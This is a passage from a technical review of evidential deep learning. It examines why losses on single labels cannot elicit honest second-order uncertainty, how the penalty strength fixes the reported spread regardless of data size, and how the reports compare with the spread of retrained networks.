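The proof therefore requires a positive number q that is less than q/2, which is impossible. Choosing a smaller q doesn't help because the bound shrinks with it, from 0.05 at q = 0.1 to 0.005 at q = 0.01.

The regression proof has the same gap. The belief in that proof gives weight w to one distribution and 1 − w to another with a lower mean, and w must be below a similar bound. If the loss is the squared error of the reported mean, that bound is w/2, so no weight w can satisfy it. This loss also meets the condition in case (i), and it is proper for the same reason as the Brier score of the mean.

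For two classes, case (ii) is sound. Let m be the believed mean probability of the label named in the condition. The expected loss of a report is its loss on that label plus (1 − m) times the extra loss it would have on the other label. Under the condition, the first term is lower for the dishonest report and the second is no higher, so the dishonest report has a lower expected loss than the honest one.

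This reasoning fails with three classes, because the condition adds up the extra losses on the other labels, whereas the expected loss weights each by its probability. The Brier score of the mean is again a counterexample. Suppose one report's mean gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0, and another's gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the photograph shows a cat, the losses are 0.98 and 0.96, so the report with the lower probability for cat has the lower loss. The extra losses on the other two labels add up to −0.2 and −0.8, which also satisfies the inequality. Yet the loss is proper, and a forecaster whose mean is (0.3, 0.7, 0) expects a loss of 0.42 from her honest report and 0.68 from the other.

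In regression, case (ii) is true but adds little. Its two inequalities together mean that someone certain of the outcome's distribution expects a lower loss from some other report, which is the definition of an improper loss. The case is still useful for testing particular losses. Bengs and colleagues show that it applies to deep evidential regression, the method of Amini and colleagues. That method's penalty multiplies the error by the stated evidence, so a forecaster who knew the mean and the noise exactly, and honestly reported unlimited evidence, would have an infinite loss whenever the outcome differed from the mean. She would expect a lower loss if she reported less evidence.

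The main conclusion holds despite these errors. No loss on single labels is strictly proper for second-order predictions, and the argument from the mean proves this without either set of conditions. Weak propriety is easy to achieve with a loss that doesn't depend on the spread, but a model can't learn the spread from such a loss.

Bengs and colleagues note that their two cases for classification do not cover every loss. In the version published at the machine learning conference ICML, they add that their results "do not completely exclude existence" of a strictly proper loss, a caveat absent from their January 2023 preprint. For losses on a single label, the argument from the mean does exclude it.

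They attribute the problem to comparing a distribution over probabilities directly with a label, and conclude that second-order learning is "necessarily Bayesian". Bayesian updating avoids the problem because it doesn't score Q against a label. But the impossibility result only rules out learning the spread from a loss on single labels, so it doesn't show that a prior is the only alternative. A spread could also come from retraining a network on different samples of the data, for example.

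### Comparing the report with a target

Shen and Wornell reply that the negative results are "of rather limited applicability". They argue that most evidential methods minimise a KL divergence between the reported distribution and a target distribution, while Bengs and colleagues analyse an expected loss over labels. The objection is correct when the target is known, because the divergence is smallest when the network outputs the target, including its spread.

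In standard evidential methods, though, the label determines the target. When a prior network is trained on one coin toss, its target is (101, 1) for heads and (1, 101) for tails. Its KL divergence is therefore a function of the report and one label, which is the kind of loss that the argument from the mean covers. This is why Ben and Dora should both report Beta(51, 51). Shen and Wornell concede that the target in these methods "may not be meaningful", and elsewhere they call it artificial.

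Their reply does successfully defend methods that obtain a target from somewhere else. They list three sources: an ensemble of networks that start from different random weights, one network with random dropout, and their own procedure based on the bootstrap, which draws many random subsets of the training data and trains a separate model on each. A single network then learns to output a Dirichlet distribution that makes those models' predictions likely. If five models gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 that a photograph shows a cat, the best report would be a distribution centred near 0.7 that covers those values.

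These methods have a sample of probabilities, which a coin with one fixed bias cannot supply, but those probabilities are models' predictions. A network that reproduces the sample faithfully reports the disagreement among those models, so its report indicates ignorance only as well as their disagreement does.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

A forecaster could also report a set of probabilities instead of Q, for example that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. The set doesn't specify which values inside it are more likely, so it has no mean, and the argument from the mean doesn't directly apply.

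Statisticians and philosophers had studied how to score such forecasts, which they call imprecise, before evidential deep learning existed. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) recounts that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalised the theorem slightly and used it to argue against the philosopher Jim Joyce. Joyce held that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational, and that imprecise probabilities represent beliefs better than single numbers do. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that he cannot hold both views.

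Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a version in which even weak propriety is impossible unless the loss is the same for every forecast. They call a loss proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every probability in the forecaster's set. We can see why this condition is too strong by comparing a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is exactly 60% with one who believes it is between 50% and 70%.

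1. For the forecaster who believes 60%, the report "60%" must do at least as well as "50–70%" when the chance of rain is 60%.
2. For the forecaster who believes 50–70%, the report "50–70%" must do at least as well at every chance in that range, including 60%. The two reports therefore tie at 60%.
3. The gap between their expected losses is a straight line when plotted against the chance of rain. It is zero at 60% and never favours "60%" anywhere between 50% and 70%, so it must be zero everywhere.

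The two reports therefore get the same loss whether or not it rains. The same steps show that reporting any single probability strictly between 0% and 100% gets the same loss as reporting the whole range, which expresses total ignorance.

Singh and colleagues attribute the difficulty to indecision. A forecaster with a set of probabilities often finds one report better under some of them and worse under others, and her belief gives her no basis for choosing. They therefore include the forecast's user, who announces a rule for turning a set of probabilities into a decision and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit.

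A fixed rule isn't enough to reward honesty. If the user always takes the midpoint, "60%" leads to the same decisions as "50–70%", so a forecaster who believes the range does no better by reporting it. Singh and colleagues have the user choose the rule at random after receiving the report. For instance, the user might draw a number w between 0 and 1 and act on the probability that lies a fraction w of the way from the lower end of the range to the upper. When she reports, the forecaster knows the distribution of w but not its value, and for each possible w she calculates her expected loss using the probability at the same point in her own range. If she believes 50–70% but reports 60%, the user acts on the wrong probability for almost every w. Under the Brier score, with all values of w equally likely, this adds an average of 0.0033 to her expected loss. Singh and colleagues prove that such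 a scheme is strictly proper if every weighting has a chance of being drawn and the user has a single best action for each probability.

This solves the problem for a forecaster who already has a set of probabilities, but it would not teach a network to produce such a set. The frequency of rain in a training set does not depend on w. If it rains on 60% of the days that look the same to the network, the network minimizes its average loss by reporting 60% for every w, and the reported range shrinks to a point. Singh and colleagues leave machine learning applications to future work.

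All three of the 2012 authors returned to the question in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025). They keep an ordinary strictly proper score for single probabilities and ask which forecasts a person with a set of probabilities would find acceptable under it. The answer depends on how she makes decisions. If she accepts any forecast that is best under at least one probability in her set, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the set, so an observer can recover it. If she chooses the forecast with the best worst-case score, the observer learns only a single number. Under the Brier score, that number is 50% if her range includes it, and otherwise the end of her range nearest 50%. For example, people with ranges of 20–90% and 50–70% would both answer 50%.

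Interval scores used in practice don't reward forecasters for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, as Konek describes, a US forecasting hub scored intervals for case numbers, hospital admissions and deaths. The score adds the width of the interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it. At the 90% level, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses. A range of 100 to 180 admissions has a loss of 80 if the outcome falls inside it and 480 if the outcome is 200. A modeller minimises her expected loss by reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles of her forecast. She can calculate these from one precise distribution over outcomes, so the width of her interval mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

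Konek pursues a weaker goal than strict propriety. He represents an imprecise forecast by the bets that the forecaster would accept, and penalises both accepting a bet that loses and failing to accept one that would have won. A forecaster with a wider set of probabilities accepts fewer bets, and so accepts fewer losing ones but misses more winning ones. Konek wants to show that for any coherent forecast, some such score makes it admissible, meaning that no rival forecast scores better in every outcome. The paper makes progress towards a proof but does not complete it. Even if it did, the score would have to be chosen to suit the forecast, so a learner could not use it to decide which forecast to make.

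In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) defend set-based methods on other grounds. They argue that no single probability distribution can fully express ignorance, because it has to divide up belief even where there is no evidence. One of their objections is that supposedly uninformative priors depend on how the problem is described. Their own example, Jeffreys' prior, is a poor one because its purpose is to avoid this dependence, but the objection does apply to Ben's flat distribution. His distribution gives a 71% chance that the probability of two heads in a row is below one half, whereas a distribution that was flat over that probability would give 50%. The set of all possible biases of the coin is the same under either description.

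They also report that, on CIFAR-10, four set-based models generally detected out-of-distribution images better than Bayesian networks and ensembles, and were more accurate and better calibrated. But detection only requires ranking inputs correctly, so these results don't show that the sets are the right size.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) presents a network that can assign belief to groups of classes, such as "cat or dog", as well as to single classes. Ten classes form 1,013 possible groups of two or more, so the network uses only a selection of them, 20 in one experiment. To compare the network with other methods, Manchingal adds the distance between the prediction and the true label to a measure of the predicted set's size, which is weighted by a trade-off parameter. A higher value favours more precise predictions, and the user sets it according to how much imprecision the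 application can tolerate.

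## What do evidential losses make a network report as data grow?

A loss on single labels cannot teach a network how wide its second-order prediction should be, so the spread that evidential networks report must come from another part of the training. For most of the standard losses, we can calculate exactly which second-order prediction minimises the expected loss. Its spread depends on the regularisation strength λ but not on the number of training labels.

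### Training without a penalty

Without a penalty, the outer log loss rewards unjustified certainty, as the outer Brier score does. With natural logarithms, a network that reports the flat Beta(1, 1) for a coin has a loss of 1 whichever side comes up. The loss falls to 0.69 if the network reports that the probability of heads is certainly one half.

Both cases follow from Jensen's inequality. Log loss and the Brier score are convex, so the average loss of several predictions is never lower than the loss of their average.

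Bengs and colleagues (2022) use this to prove that the report with the lowest total loss is a single point, whatever the sample size. For a coin, that point is the observed frequency of heads, so the best report is "certainly 0.7" after 7 heads in 10 tosses and "certainly 1" after one toss that lands heads. This meets the second of their two minimal demands, because the frequency converges to the true probability, but it fails the first, because the reported uncertainty is zero from the first toss and so cannot fall as data grow.

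A real network's Beta distributions never quite collapse to points, because their parameters would have to be infinite and training stops long before that. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, relies on this and combines early stopping with a reward for high entropy to keep its distributions from collapsing. It treats evidential learning as a useful heuristic. The spread that remains depends partly on when training stopped.

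### What the penalty adds

The usual remedy is to add λ times the KL divergence from Q to a flat prior. With two outcomes, that divergence is the average of log Q(θ) over Q. If the true probability of heads is p, the expected loss is the average over Q of

−p log θ − (1 − p) log(1 − θ) + λ log Q(θ).

Taking λ outside and combining the logarithms gives λ times the average over Q of

log [ Q(θ) / (θ^(p/λ) · (1 − θ)^((1−p)/λ)) ].

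Apart from a constant factor, the denominator is the density of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + p/λ and 1 + (1 − p)/λ. The expected loss is therefore λ times the KL divergence from Q to that Beta distribution, plus a constant, and it is lowest when the two are identical. Shen and Wornell prove the general version. With any number of classes and a Dirichlet prior, the best report is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

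prior parameters + (1/λ) × true class probabilities.

With λ = 0.01, a flat prior and a true probability of 0.7, the best report is Beta(71, 31), which has a standard deviation of 0.045. When the network is trained on a finite number of tosses, the observed frequency replaces the true probability. The table compares the result with ordinary Bayesian updating from the same flat prior.

| Heads / tosses | Bayesian report | Standard deviation | Lowest evidential loss, λ = 0.01 | Standard deviation |
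|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.24 | Beta(101, 1) | 0.01 |
| 7 / 10 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.13 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.045 |
| 70 / 100 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.045 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.045 |
| 7,000 / 10,000 | Beta(7001, 3001) | 0.0046 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.045 |

The loss makes the network report uncertainty as if every input had 1/λ labels, here 100. The report has the right width only when an input really has 100 labels. After ten tosses, it is about three times too narrow, and after 10,000 it is ten times too wide.

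The evidential report also fails the first minimal demand, because its stated uncertainty rises on average as data accumulate. If the coin's true probability is 0.7, the variance of the report averages 0.0001 after one toss, 0.0019 after ten and 0.0021 in the long run. This happens because small samples often have lopsided frequencies, and a lopsided Beta distribution is narrower than a balanced one with the same total.

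The same problem arises within a single training set. Suppose a network learns about two coins that both landed heads 70% of the time, one over 10 tosses and the other over 10,000. The loss is lowest when the network reports Beta(71, 31) for both. Similarly, at the optimum, a network trained on photographs would report as much evidence for a rare breed of dog as for a common one if the labels were equally consistent.

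### Which losses this covers

The result applies directly to the reversed prior-network loss on labelled data and to the posterior-network loss. It also extends to numerical outcomes, including the regression versions of both methods. The outer Brier score with the same penalty also has a fixed target, although not a Dirichlet distribution.

Sensoy and colleagues' original penalty differs because it does not apply to evidence for the correct class. If a kind of photograph always has the label "cat", the network can keep adding evidence for "cat" without penalty, and each addition lowers the Brier score. Full certainty then minimizes the loss, just as it does without a penalty. Deep evidential regression also falls outside the theorem, but Shen and Wornell cite work by Meinert and colleagues showing that the report that minimizes its loss is also degenerate, which suggests that its good results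 are an accident of how training proceeds.

Changing the formula rarely helps, for a more general reason. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) writes the classical objective as an average over inputs, labels and the probabilities drawn from the network's Dirichlet output. Copying every example in a dataset ten times doesn't change such an average, so it doesn't change the report that minimises it. If a loss doesn't include the sample size, more data can change the report only by changing the frequencies in the dataset.

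### Tests on trained networks

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the target at every input, so Shen and Wornell checked whether real networks behave the same way. They trained evidential classifiers on image datasets of increasing size and measured accuracy and average mutual information on held-out test images. Accuracy rose as the training set grew, but the mutual information stayed almost constant. They found the same pattern on artificial data made up of three clusters of points in a plane.

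The reported aleatoric uncertainty is no more reliable. It should depend only on how random the labels are, but its target also changes with λ. In a problem with ten classes, a photograph that is certainly a cat has a true aleatoric uncertainty of 0 bits. If λ is 0.1, the target Dirichlet has a parameter of 11 for cat and 1 for each of the other nine classes, and its average entropy is 2.1 bits, out of a maximum of 3.3. The average entropy falls to 0.62 bits when λ is 0.01 and to 0.01 bits when λ is 0.0001. Shen and Wornell found that the aleatoric uncertainty of trained networks also varied with λ.

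So a very uncertain output does not necessarily mean that the network lacks information. In Bengs and colleagues' example of a fair coin with λ = 1, a learner given the exact probability of heads would still minimise its loss by reporting Beta(1.5, 1.5), whose standard deviation of 0.25 is close to the 0.29 of a flat distribution. Concentrating the prediction reduces the expected loss only a little, and the penalty outweighs that reduction. Bengs and colleagues suggest reading a flat report in such a case as "knowing the prediction does not matter".

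### Errors in the earlier proofs

Two years before Shen and Wornell, Bengs and colleagues proved two theorems that led to a similar conclusion about penalised losses. If λ is too large, the report never converges to the truth, which violates the second demand (Theorem 2). If λ is too small, the loss violates the first demand (Theorem 3), and the proof of this relies on the best report still being a single point.

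Shen and Wornell found that both proofs wrongly take the differential entropy of a point mass to be 0. Differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities, can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which falls without limit as w shrinks to 0, so the entropy of a point mass is minus infinity. Since the penalty is −λ times the entropy, complete certainty has an infinite loss for any positive λ.

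This removes the basis for Theorem 3, because a weak penalty makes the best report narrow but never a single point. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds, in a stronger form, because every positive λ leaves a fixed spread however much data there is. The log loss still cannot meet both demands, since the report fails the first when λ is zero and the second when λ is any positive constant.

Bengs and colleagues concluded from the simulations in their 2022 paper that uncertainty does not decrease with sample size, but their table shows a decrease. They simulated up to 100,000 tosses of two coins, one fair and one with a 5% chance of heads, and searched for the report that minimised the Brier score plus a penalty. They measured the report's entropy after dividing the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 bins, so a report confined to one bin has an entropy of 0 and a flat one has 9.97. For the fair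 coin with λ = 0.1, the entropy is 6.53 after 100 tosses and 4.87 after 1,000.

Many entries with the same ratio of λ to the number of tosses N also agree closely. For example, the entropy is 6.53 both for λ = 0.1 with 100 tosses and for λ = 10 with 10,000. We would expect this if the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset. The best report would then be close to a normal distribution with variance λ/(2N), which gives exactly 6.53 and 4.87 for the two sample sizes above. If the penalty applied to every toss, as in the paper's definition of the loss, the entropy for λ = 0.1 would be about 9.7 at every sample size. The table therefore seems to describe a different loss from the one in the theorems, and is not good evidence about how evidential networks behave.

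Comparing the two coins does reveal a separate weakness of the Brier score. The entropies for the two coins are nearly identical, although the frequency of a rare event varies less from sample to sample than the frequency of heads on a fair coin. After 10,000 tosses, a Bayesian's posterior standard deviation would be 0.005 for the fair coin and 0.002 for the biased one.

### Letting λ depend on the data

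A flat report about a coin is reasonable before the first toss and unreasonable after 10,000, but a loss that depends only on the report and one label penalizes it equally in both cases. Bengs and colleagues therefore consider lowering λ as the dataset grows, but they object that someone outside the network would then control its uncertainty.

For a single coin, setting λ = 1/N makes the target Beta(1 + heads, 1 + tails), which is the Bayesian answer, because every label concerns the same coin. With 50,000 different photographs, λ = 1/50,000 would lead the network to treat each photograph as if it had 50,000 labels of its own. The right λ for a photograph depends on how many training photographs are informative about it. That number is larger for common subjects than for rare ones, and it depends on how the network generalises, so no single λ can be right for all inputs.

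Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't require anyone to supply this number. It applies one prior to the network's weights as a whole, and that prior's influence fades as labels accumulate. An evidential loss applies its prior to every training example, so each new label adds another copy of the prior.

Users choose λ by hand, and their choices imply very different amounts of evidence. Shen and Wornell's default of 0.0001 corresponds to 10,000 labels per input. The original posterior network's value of 0.00001 corresponds to 100,000, twice the number of training images in CIFAR-10. *probly* (2026), a software library of uncertainty methods, trains its evidential classifier with the outer Brier score and raises λ to a final value of 1 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.01 on the much larger ImageNet.

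Posterior networks have the same problem, even though they multiply an estimated density by the number of training examples in each class. Their loss is still lowest when the evidence at a training input totals 1/λ. The encoder can reach that total with a small dataset by packing the examples more tightly in the latent space, which raises their density.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Several recent variants aim to make evidential uncertainty more reliable. The arguments above suggest checking whether the report that minimises each variant's loss depends on the amount of data.

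*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a mixture of Dirichlets. The network outputs ordinary Dirichlet parameters, a bonus τ and a set of class weights. Each component of the mixture adds the bonus to a different class, so Q can have more than one peak. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, the network put separate peaks near "7" and "9", whereas a standard evidential network gave a single overconfident peak.

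Their loss is the outer squared error plus a term that trains the class weights to match the labels. It includes neither the sample size nor a penalty on concentration. As the Dirichlet parameters grow in proportion to the true class probabilities, the variance shrinks towards zero and the mean stays correct, so the optimum is again full certainty. In practice, spectral normalisation keeps the evidence finite by limiting how strongly each layer can amplify its input. This limit is part of the network's design and doesn't depend on the number of labels.

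Yet when Yoon and Kim trained networks with the method on seven subsets of CIFAR-10, from 500 images to 50,000, average epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, as it should. Standard evidential learning and another recent variant showed no consistent trend.

One possible explanation is that the predictions became more decisive. Yoon and Kim measure epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the class probabilities, which falls when the mean prediction approaches 0 or 1, even if the evidence stays the same. With two classes and Dirichlet parameters that sum to 100, the summed variance is 0.0048 for a mean of 0.6 and 0.0002 for a mean of 0.99. A network that only became more accurate would therefore show a large drop in measured uncertainty. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from a real response to the number of labels. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method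 still relies on external regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty.

*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports a similar decline on CIFAR-10 for MoDEX, a related method. It concludes more modestly that MoDEX shares the general limitations of evidential methods, and recommends using its uncertainty for relative comparisons between inputs.

Other proposals give the loss a Bayesian derivation. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats training on one example as a Bayesian update in which the label counts τ times (a different τ from the bonus above). The resulting loss is the outer log loss plus 1/τ times the KL divergence from the prior. This is the earlier loss with λ = 1/τ, so for a fixed τ the best report is still the prior plus τ times the true class probabilities.

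They replace the usual hand-set penalty schedule with a formula that divides a constant by the total evidence the network has output so far in training. That total can only grow, so τ falls with each pass through the data and the target moves back towards the prior. Longer training on the same labels therefore lowers the target evidence, whereas a Bayesian would not change her report after rereading the same data.

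Liu and colleagues concede that evidential uncertainty does not go to zero even with unlimited data. They interpret it as the "distributional uncertainty" of Malinin and Gales, and treat uncertainty about the network's weights as a separate quantity that the method doesn't represent. They also show that when the total evidence S is large, the mutual information is approximately (K − 1)/(2S), using natural logarithms, where K is the number of classes, so λ or τ determines the reported uncertainty by fixing S.

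*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the same kind of loss from variational inference, a standard technique for approximating Bayesian answers, and adds a network layer that stops the evidence from growing excessively. Both derivations are Bayesian for a single label, but neither includes the accumulation of labels across the dataset that makes a Bayesian's uncertainty shrink.

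Pandey and colleagues studied training examples from which evidential networks learn nothing. In one experiment, they trained a network on just four handwritten digits, without a penalty. It learned two of them but remained stuck at zero evidence for the other two, so it reported complete ignorance about them even though it had seen their labels in every pass. The loss would have been lowest if the network had reported full certainty for all four. A network's stated uncertainty may therefore reflect a failure of training, even when we know the optimum.

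The term added to restore learning has a weight of K/S, so it is strongest when there is no evidence, and it switches off once the output for the correct class is positive. It does not bring the sample size into the loss or limit the evidence for a label that never varies.

Shen and Wornell's bootstrap procedure trains an evidential network to match the predictions of other classifiers, so its target depends on the data. They used 100 classifiers, each trained on a random 80% of the training set. As the training set grew, the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily towards zero.

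## Does the report match how much retrained networks would differ?

Nobody can observe a network's epistemic uncertainty directly, but an experimenter who controls the source of the data can measure something close to it by drawing a new training set of the same size, retraining the network from scratch and measuring how much its predictions change. Jürgens and colleagues made this into a formal test and found that the epistemic uncertainty reported by evidential networks does not match that change.

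### A yardstick from retraining

They define the reference distribution at an input x as the distribution of first-order predictions for x over all the training sets of size N that the data source could produce. To approximate it, they draw many such sets, train an ordinary network on each and collect the predictions for x.

For a coin, the first-order prediction is the observed frequency of heads. If the true probability is 0.7, the frequencies from repeated experiments have a standard deviation of 0.14 with 10 tosses, 0.046 with 100 and 0.0046 with 10,000. The penalised log loss with λ = 0.01 is lowest when the reported standard deviation is 0.045, whatever the sample size, so the report matches the spread across repeated experiments only near 100 tosses.

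Jürgens and colleagues call their choice of reference distribution pragmatic, because they don't expect a definite answer on how to represent epistemic uncertainty. They reason that a second-order learner extends a first-order one, so it should report how uncertain the first-order result is. That result varies because the training data are a random sample. The reference distribution captures this variation without a prior, and anyone with simulated data can estimate it.

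Bayesians also have some reason to judge a report by how much retrained networks would differ. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) study a version of the bootstrap that randomly reweights the training data. They prove that as data grow, the mutual information among the refitted models approaches the Bayesian value if the model can represent the true probabilities and meets some standard conditions. In a simulation with a simple classifier, a two-parameter logistic regression, 100 refits looked almost the same as 100 draws from the Bayesian posterior. Neural networks generally fail one of the conditions because many settings of their weights give identical predictions.

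The reference distribution leaves out any error that all the retrained networks share. If they all smooth away a narrow peak in the true curve, they will agree there and all be wrong. The distribution's spread can also be too small to reflect how little a learner knows. After a single toss of a two-headed coin, every retrained learner predicts heads with certainty, so the reference distribution has no spread, even though one toss is very little evidence.

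### One likelihood, many reports

Theorem 3.2 of Jürgens and colleagues concerns losses computed from the average prediction, with no penalty term. Many second-order distributions can share the same average prediction and therefore have the same loss, as Dirichlet distributions with parameters (8, 3, 1) and (80, 30, 10) do.

In deep evidential regression, the average prediction is a Student-t curve with squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom. When α = 2, the settings β = 1, ν = 1 and β = 1.8, ν = 9 both give a squared scale of 1, so they fit any dataset equally well. But the epistemic variance, β/(ν(α − 1)), is 1 for the first setting and 0.2 for the second. The table adds two more settings that give the same curve.

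| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2 |

The data determine the total variance, but any division of it into aleatoric and epistemic parts fits the data equally well. Even infinitely many labels would not help to choose between these divisions.

Counts are an exception. For the number of bicycles rented in an hour, the second-order distribution is a Gamma distribution over the average rate, and each Gamma distribution gives a different average prediction. The loss therefore picks out one report, but the spread of that report depends on how much rentals vary from hour to hour rather than on how many hours the network has seen. If hourly rentals have a mean of 10 and a variance of 20, and their distribution has the shape that this model assumes,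 the best report always gives the rate a standard deviation of 3.2.

### Why deep evidential regression seemed to work

The penalty that Amini and colleagues add, λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α), favours the same row of the table whatever the data. It is smaller when ν is smaller, so with α held fixed the loss always improves as ν moves towards zero and β shrinks to keep the curve unchanged. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) identified this path in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* and call it a valley in the loss. A network that followed it to the end would report no evidence at any training input and label all of its uncertainty epistemic.

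Meinert and colleagues repeated the original test on the noisy cubic curve to find out why the method had still given sensible results. They drew 1,000 points with a noise standard deviation of 3, then trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They recorded the outputs throughout the 500 epochs (passes through the data).

They found that ν depends on how quickly the network learns each part of the curve. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error. With λ = 0.01, the penalty's slope with respect to ν is 0.2 where the prediction is off by 10 and 0.02 where it is off by 1. Errors are largest at the start of training, so the first epochs largely determine how small ν becomes at each input. The reported epistemic uncertainty therefore mostly reflects where the network was slow to learn. In this example, the cube is largest in magnitude at the two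 ends of the range, so early errors are probably largest there too. That would help explain why the uncertainty keeps rising beyond the ends.

The other parameters keep ν from collapsing. The optimiser adjusts ν, β and α together, and must first bring the width of the Student-t curve to about 3 to match the noise. It starts down the valley only after that, when the errors are smaller and the push is weaker. When Meinert and colleagues added a similar penalty to an ordinary likelihood, without these entangled parameters, ν fell almost immediately to zero within the computer's precision.

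The aleatoric estimate was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The networks had settled at α ≈ 2. With that value and a width of 3, the formulas give an epistemic standard deviation of about 4.2, so almost all of the noise was counted as epistemic uncertainty.

Meinert and colleagues instead suggest using the width of the Student-t curve as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as a relative indicator of epistemic uncertainty. They also divide the error in the penalty by this width, so that noise alone doesn't lower ν. They tested this on a flat line with a very narrow spike in the middle and noise ten times larger to the right of the spike than to the left. Under the original penalty, the difference in noise made the epistemic estimate lopsided. Under the revised loss, the estimate was roughly symmetric around the spike, which the network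 had failed to fit.

On the indoor depth images that Amini and colleagues had used, the new reading, 1/√ν, was less helpful than the original epistemic estimate, which was almost identical to the width of the curve. Meinert and colleagues then trained an ordinary network that predicts only a mean and a variance. As training went on, its standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating indoor images from outdoor driving scenes. They expect the same change to explain much of the evidential network's success on this task, which would mean that the second-order distribution contributed little to it.

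### The penalty as a budget

Theorem 3.4 of Jürgens and colleagues covers the more common penalty, the KL divergence from a fixed distribution such as a flat one. Minimising a loss plus λ times this penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss alone while keeping the penalty, summed over all training inputs, below a limit that depends on λ. They call this limit an "uncertainty budget".

The penalty grows as reports become more concentrated, so a limit on it caps the network's total confidence and sets a minimum for its total uncertainty. Training objectives that average outside the loss function reward concentration, so the network uses all the confidence the limit allows, and the penalty's weight, λ, fixes the total in practice. In classification, objectives that average inside the loss function don't depend on the spread, so even a very weak penalty alone determines it. In both cases the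 experimenter sets the amount of uncertainty, whereas the reference distribution narrows as the training set grows.

The theorem establishes only that, for any source of data, the report differs from the reference for some λ and some input. Shen, Wornell and colleagues use their formula for the best report to derive a stronger version, in which the report differs from the reference at every λ. The difference can still be small, as in the example of the coin tossed 100 times. In practice, choosing λ is difficult because a value that suits one sample size or input will not suit the others.

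### Comparing reports with retrained networks

Jürgens and colleagues tested networks on a problem with a single input x and a yes-or-no label. The inputs were drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5, and the chance of a yes was 0.5 + 0.4 sin 2πx, which rises from 50% at x = 0 to 90% at x = 0.25 and falls back to 50% at x = 0.5. The curve is simple, but the labels are so random that a network needs a lot of data to learn it precisely.

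The training sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. For each size, 100 ordinary networks, each trained on a separately drawn training set, provided an estimate of the reference distribution. Both kinds of network had two hidden layers of 32 units, but the evidential networks had two outputs instead of one, which were the parameters of a Beta distribution. The evidential networks trained for 5,000 epochs on the log loss, with the average over the Beta distribution taken either inside or outside the loss, and with either no penalty or an entropy penalty at λ = 0.01.

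With outer averaging and no penalty, the 95% bounds were a thin band around the mean prediction, close to the single point that the theory predicts. The penalty widened the band, but it still differed substantially from the reference at all three sample sizes, most of all beyond x = 0.5, where there were no training data. Inside the sampled range, the mismatch arises because the formula for the best report gives the same target whether the network is trained on 100 examples or 1,000. At x = 0.25, that target is Beta(91, 11), with a standard deviation of 0.03. Beyond x = 0.5, neither the loss nor the penalty has any terms, so the bounds there depend on how the network extrapolates.

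Inner averaging gave wider bounds in the run that Jürgens and colleagues plotted. The wider bounds also differed from the reference, and another run on the same data could look very different.

They then varied λ from 0 to 0.5 and measured the Wasserstein distance between report and reference, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was relatively high both inside and outside the sampled range. Changing λ had little effect on this pattern, even though the non-zero values imply target standard deviations at x = 0.25 from about 0.01 to 0.2 under outer averaging.

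Some of this distance is unavoidable because each network is trained on only one training set. Its report is centred on its own prediction, while the reference is centred on the average prediction of all the retrained networks. For the coin with 100 tosses, a report of exactly the right width would still be about 0.04 from the reference on average. Jürgens and colleagues did not run the same test on a bootstrap or a Bayesian network, so the distances don't show how much worse evidential networks are than the alternatives.

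A second experiment, which doesn't depend on the reference, compared 40 networks trained on the same 1,000 examples for up to 15,000 epochs. Only their random starting weights differed. With outer averaging and no penalty, both Beta parameters were still growing at the end, so the stated confidence depended on when training stopped. The penalty greatly slowed this growth. With inner averaging, the parameters varied widely from run to run, as expected from Theorem 3.2, and a penalty substantially reduced the variation. The penalty therefore makes the reports more stable, but networks can agree on a spread that is wrong.

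The appendix repeats the study on the noisy cubic curve, using 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and networks with one hidden layer of 32 units. The evidential networks' mean predictions closely matched those of the reference networks, but their epistemic uncertainty did not. With outer averaging, the distribution of the curve's height shrank towards a point, and the penalty did not bring it closer to the reference. The distribution of the noise variance had not settled after 5,000 epochs and was harder to interpret. Results with inner averaging again varied widely from run to run. The evidential networks used an entropy penalty instead of the one Amini and colleagues designed, so this part of the study does not test deep evidential regression exactly as published.

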